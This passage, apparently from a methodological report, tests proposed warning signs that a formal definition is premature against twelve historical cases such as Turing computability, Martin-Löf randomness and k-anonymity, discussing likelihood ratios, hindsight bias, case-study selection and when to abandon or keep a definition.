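Chance alone could easily produce this result. If six failures and six successes were assigned to the definitions at random, at least two of the three with early patches would be failures half the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger when patches of any date are counted. Six definitions have them, and five of those failed. Random assignment would put at least five failures among those six only about 4% of the time.

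The starting odds are also artificial, because they only reflect the number of cases on each side, six failures and six successes. If nine in ten new definitions fail, seeing early patches raises the probability of failure from 90% to 95%. If only one in five fails, it raises the probability from 20% to 33%. Nobody knows the true share. The medical guide describes the same two weaknesses: the starting probability is hard to estimate, and the ratios often have wide margins of error.

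### Raw signs and sharpened ones

Earlier sections suggested a stricter version of each sign. The table below compares how many of the six failures and six successes ever showed each version.

| Sign | Stricter version | Raw: failures, successes | Stricter: failures, successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | No known argument, including a theorem people need, rules out the rivals | 5, 3 | 5, 2 |
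| Representation | People have no reason to prefer one representation, and verdicts they need change | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Trivialization | Critics can't trace it to an assumption that people could give up | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Counterexamples | A recipe produces more of them, and people would lose nothing by accepting them | 6, 2 | 6, 0 |
| Patches | One result defeats every patch of the same kind | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |
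| Guidance | Nearly all results are about the definition, and a rival already does better | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The stricter versions remove six of the eight false alarms, but also lose five of the 22 hits. Most of the lost hits are in the row for patches. Only the diagonal argument and Ville's theorem rule out a whole family of patches, and no comparable result exists for the patches to explanation, Ayer's criterion or k-anonymity.

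A recipe for counterexamples is not enough to show that a formalization is premature, because some successful formalizations have one too. Changing the numbers in Weierstrass's function gives an endless supply of continuous curves without slopes, and any good hash function yields two variables whose mutual information is high but unusable. Continuity and Shannon's measure count as successes only because people had reasons to keep them despite these cases. A theorem about limits justified keeping continuity, and the need for a cautious upper bound justified keeping Shannon's measure.

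The stricter versions were bound to do well here, since most of their extra clauses come from these same false alarms. The clause about losing nothing, for example, was added because of the continuity case. By the standards for judging a patch, the signs now need to succeed on cases they were not made for.

### Why the figures are too good

Doctors who evaluate medical tests face many of the same problems. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that a test looks better than it will in a clinic when researchers compare clearly ill patients with clearly healthy ones, because many people in a clinic fall somewhere in between. A review of 184 studies found that this design overestimated a test's performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population.

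The sample of twelve definitions consists of famous failures and textbook successes. A new definition is more likely to be a less clear-cut case, like the two measures of ecological stability, which ecologists still use side by side.

Researchers also drop many definitions without publishing an objection, and these forgotten failures never appear in a history of counterexamples. If there were one forgotten failure for each of the six in the table, the hit rate for counterexamples would drop from 100% to 50%, and the ratio from 3 to 1.5. The figures for trivialization and patches would fall too, because these signs appear only after critics and defenders take an interest in a definition.

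The ten-year limit also affects the results. Pavlou and colleagues warn against choosing a threshold after seeing the data, especially in a small study. A limit of 13 years would include the proofs against Popper's definition and Hempel and Oppenheim's, raising the number of early hits for trivialization from one to at least three. It would also make Weierstrass's function an early false alarm if we date the ε–δ definition from 1861.

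Multiplying the ratios for several signs is valid only if the signs are independent within each group, and these are not. For a definition with a trivialization result, many counterexamples and several patches, multiplying gives 9 × 3 × 5 = 135, which turns even odds into a probability of more than 99%. Much of that 135 comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly. The short proof against Popper's definition is itself a source of counterexamples, so it is counted under two signs, and people patch a definition because they have seen counterexamples.

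Three of the failures also define philosophical concepts (explanation, closeness to truth and meaningfulness), while all six successes come from mathematics or computer science. A sign could therefore seem to predict failure when it only distinguishes philosophy from mathematics. If we leave out the three philosophical definitions, trivialization appears in only one failure, and that case is disputed. The evidence for counterexamples and patches is much stronger, since all three remaining failures have both.

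### Knowing how the story ends

Everyone who codes these cases already knows which definitions failed. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) found that people who learned how a historical event had turned out judged that outcome more likely and changed their minds about which facts had been relevant. They were largely unaware of this influence and overestimated what they would have known without being told.

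Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants in the relevant study, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it could easily have influenced the judgments here. The argument column depends entirely on what a reader "could have found", and a gap in Ayer's argument is easy to find after reading Church's review.

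The stricter version of the counterexample sign has a related weakness. It depends on whether people would lose anything by accepting the counterexamples. People who rely on a definition are likely to keep it, so checking for this sign comes close to checking whether the definition succeeded. Pavlou and colleagues call the medical equivalent incorporation bias, which occurs when a test's result helps determine the diagnosis that researchers use to judge the test.

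Documents from the time partly protect against hindsight bias. For example, Church's letter about Gödel's doubts shows that a good logician could have had doubts at the time. It would be better to have the definitions and early reviews judged by people who don't know the outcomes, but it would be hard to find logicians who don't already know about Turing's work.

### An earlier attempt to test such claims

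Philosophers have tried before to test general claims about science against historical cases. A major attempt was *Scrutinizing Science*, which Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan edited in 1988. McAllister (2018) recounts in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science* that the team collected about 250 claims about scientific change from Kuhn, Feyerabend, Lakatos and Larry Laudan. The editors then commissioned studies to test 32 of them.

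They concluded that large-scale theories are important in the physical sciences, but found no basis for the supposed importance of novel predictions. The second finding counts less against the last warning sign, which comes from Lakatos, than against his own standard, because the sign doesn't require the results to be unexpected.

McAllister thinks the project's method was badly flawed. Nearly all the 32 claims were about tendencies, for example that younger scientists are the first to accept a new theory, and one detailed history can't establish or refute a tendency. He prefers a study that the philosopher David Hull and two colleagues published in 1978. For 67 British scientists, they recorded only how old each was in 1859, when Darwin published *The Origin of Species*, and at what age each accepted evolution, if ever. Those who accepted it by 1869 were 39.6 years old on average in 1859,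 and the others were 48.1. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation, and the older scientists who accepted evolution did so as quickly as the younger ones.

Claims about warning signs describe tendencies, so testing them requires a few facts about each of many definitions. If early patches kept their present rates, a sample of 60 failures and 60 successes would show them in 20 failures and 10 successes. Randomly shuffling the failure and success labels would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time, compared with 50% for the present table.

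Choosing the sample would be the hard part. Doctors often recruit every suitable patient who arrives during a fixed period, which stops them from picking convenient ones. A historian could similarly take every formal definition that a journal published in a given decade. In *Towards a Methodology for Integrated History and Philosophy of Science*, Scholl and Räz suggest drawing cases at random from a database, but note that no suitable database exists.

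A larger sample could still be too narrow. Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, asks whether the earlier project's exclusive use of the physical sciences affected its conclusions. Cushing (1989), in *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, likes the idea of testing models of scientific change but doubts that it makes sense to test a massive list of separate claims from a few philosophers. Both concerns apply here, since none of the twelve definitions comes from biology or economics and several of the signs draw heavily on Carnap and Lakatos.

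### Pitt's dilemma

The philosopher Joseph Pitt had a more basic objection to arguing from historical cases, which he set out in *The Dilemma of Case Studies* (Pitt, 2001). A philosopher who picks a case because it fits a thesis may have manipulated the history to make it fit. A philosopher who starts from the case has no good way to reach a general thesis, because it is unreasonable to generalize from one case, or even two or three. Pitt concluded that "even very good case studies do no philosophical work", and at best help philosophers find ideas.

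He added that the concepts also change. Galileo observed by looking through a telescope, but a picture from a space probe near Jupiter reaches us only after instruments have encoded, transmitted and decoded it. The concept of a definition may have changed in a similar way. Nineteenth-century mathematicians and the computer scientists who proposed k-anonymity may have wanted different things from a definition, so anyone who puts both in a single table is assuming a uniformity that may not exist.

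The best answer to the worry about bias in picking cases is to say how one picked them. This report uses these twelve because their histories are well documented and their outcomes are clear, which favours famous cases. Scholl and Räz also recommend looking for hard cases, those that a thesis will have most trouble with. For the warning signs, these are successes that looked bad, such as set theory with its ad hoc restriction, and failures that looked good, such as k-anonymity with its well-motivated patches. Bolinska and Martin, in *Negotiating History*, add that bias is possible but not inevitable, and that other scholars can point out cases an author has overlooked.

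Another way to choose cases comes from Burian, in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*. He recommends grouping studies that follow one problem over time or compare different approaches to it. Three pairs in the table share a target:

- primitive recursion and Turing computability
- von Mises's collectives and Martin-Löf randomness
- k-anonymity and differential privacy

Comparing definitions within each pair removes the imbalance between philosophy and mathematics. In all three pairs, the definition that failed had counterexamples and patches, and its successor had neither. The argument check separates the failed definition from its successor in two pairs. Representation dependence flags the failed definition in one pair but the successor in another. Some successors had an advantage, though, because their authors could learn what was wrong with the earlier definition.

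Pitt's point about generalizing is harder to answer. Scholl and Räz reply that a case need not confirm or refute a thesis outright, and that philosophers can use it to improve one part of the thesis at a time. The stricter signs came about this way, but improving a sign on old cases doesn't show how often it will be right about new ones. The most sensible approach seems to be McAllister's, which uses detailed histories to come up with hypotheses and large samples to test them. Until someone collects a large sample, the likelihood ratios above are only good enough to rank the signs roughly.

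### What to do when a sign appears

With ratios this uncertain, a single sign rarely justifies abandoning a definition. Let p be the probability that the definition is premature, W the work that people would waste by continuing with a premature one, and L what they would lose by dropping a good one. On average, stopping is better than continuing only if

$$pW>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{L}{W}$$

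Early patches gave odds of 2 to 1 that a definition was bad. At those odds, people should stop only if dropping a good definition would do less than twice as much harm as continuing with a bad one. Someone who had dropped Turing's definition in 1937 would have lost far more than the few years they might waste on a bad definition. But there are other options besides stopping and carrying on unchanged.

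The easiest fix is to narrow the target. This works if the definition correctly describes something more limited that people still want. Primitive recursion, for example, is a good account of what programs can do if every loop runs for a number of rounds fixed in advance. We can check that a narrower target is genuine by trying to describe it without mentioning the counterexamples. "Polyhedra that we can stretch flat after removing one face" passes this test, but "polyhedra other than picture frames and hollow cubes" fails because it only lists the exceptions.

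People can also keep the definition as a model without claiming that it captures the target. A theorist can study AIXI to learn what an agent with unlimited computing power could do, without treating its score as a measure of intelligence. The theorist then needs to track which results depend on the part that is wrong, such as any ranking of agents that a different universal machine would reverse.

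If one result shows that a whole family of patches fails, it is time to look for a different idea. One way to start is to write down what all the versions share and consider what a definition without it would look like. For example, von Mises, Wald and Church all relied on proportions in selected tosses, and Martin-Löf's definition did without them. Meanwhile, other researchers can keep using the old definition.

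Stopping makes sense when the definition has no narrower use, nobody needs it as a model, and the people working on it have something better to work on. Work can also resume later, because a published definition remains available. Mathematicians took up Grassmann's theory more than twenty years after he first published it.

### The case for formalizing early

People often come to understand a target through a failed definition, so they can't always avoid premature definitions by waiting until they understand it thoroughly. Nobody could have proved that ordinary recursion leaves something out until an exact class replaced the informal notion of "calculable". Ackermann then proved it, and Kleene later said precisely what was missing.

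Several other failures were as informative. Ville's theorem corrected a natural mistake about randomness, and Tichý and Miller's proof corrected one about false theories. Each proof required a definition exact enough to refute. Vaguer versions of the same ideas might have survived much longer, because their defenders could have reinterpreted them after each objection.

But not every success needed a failed predecessor. Turing did not reach his definition by repairing primitive recursion, and Dwork and her colleagues did not wait for the patches on k-anonymity to fail. We also can't tell from the histories how quickly people would have found the better definitions if nobody had proposed the worse ones. The early failures gave people exact results to work with, but that doesn't prove the failures saved time.

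The harm done by a premature definition depends largely on who relies on it. A logician who publishes one may waste some colleagues' time and get a critical review, but may also get a useful theorem. That is a good reason to formalize early in research, especially if the author says which cases would count against the definition. Logicians can also stop using a definition that fails, as they could with Popper's after 1974. Haste is much harder to defend when other people will bear the consequences. A hospital that has published a k-anonymous table can't take back what its readers have learned about the patients.
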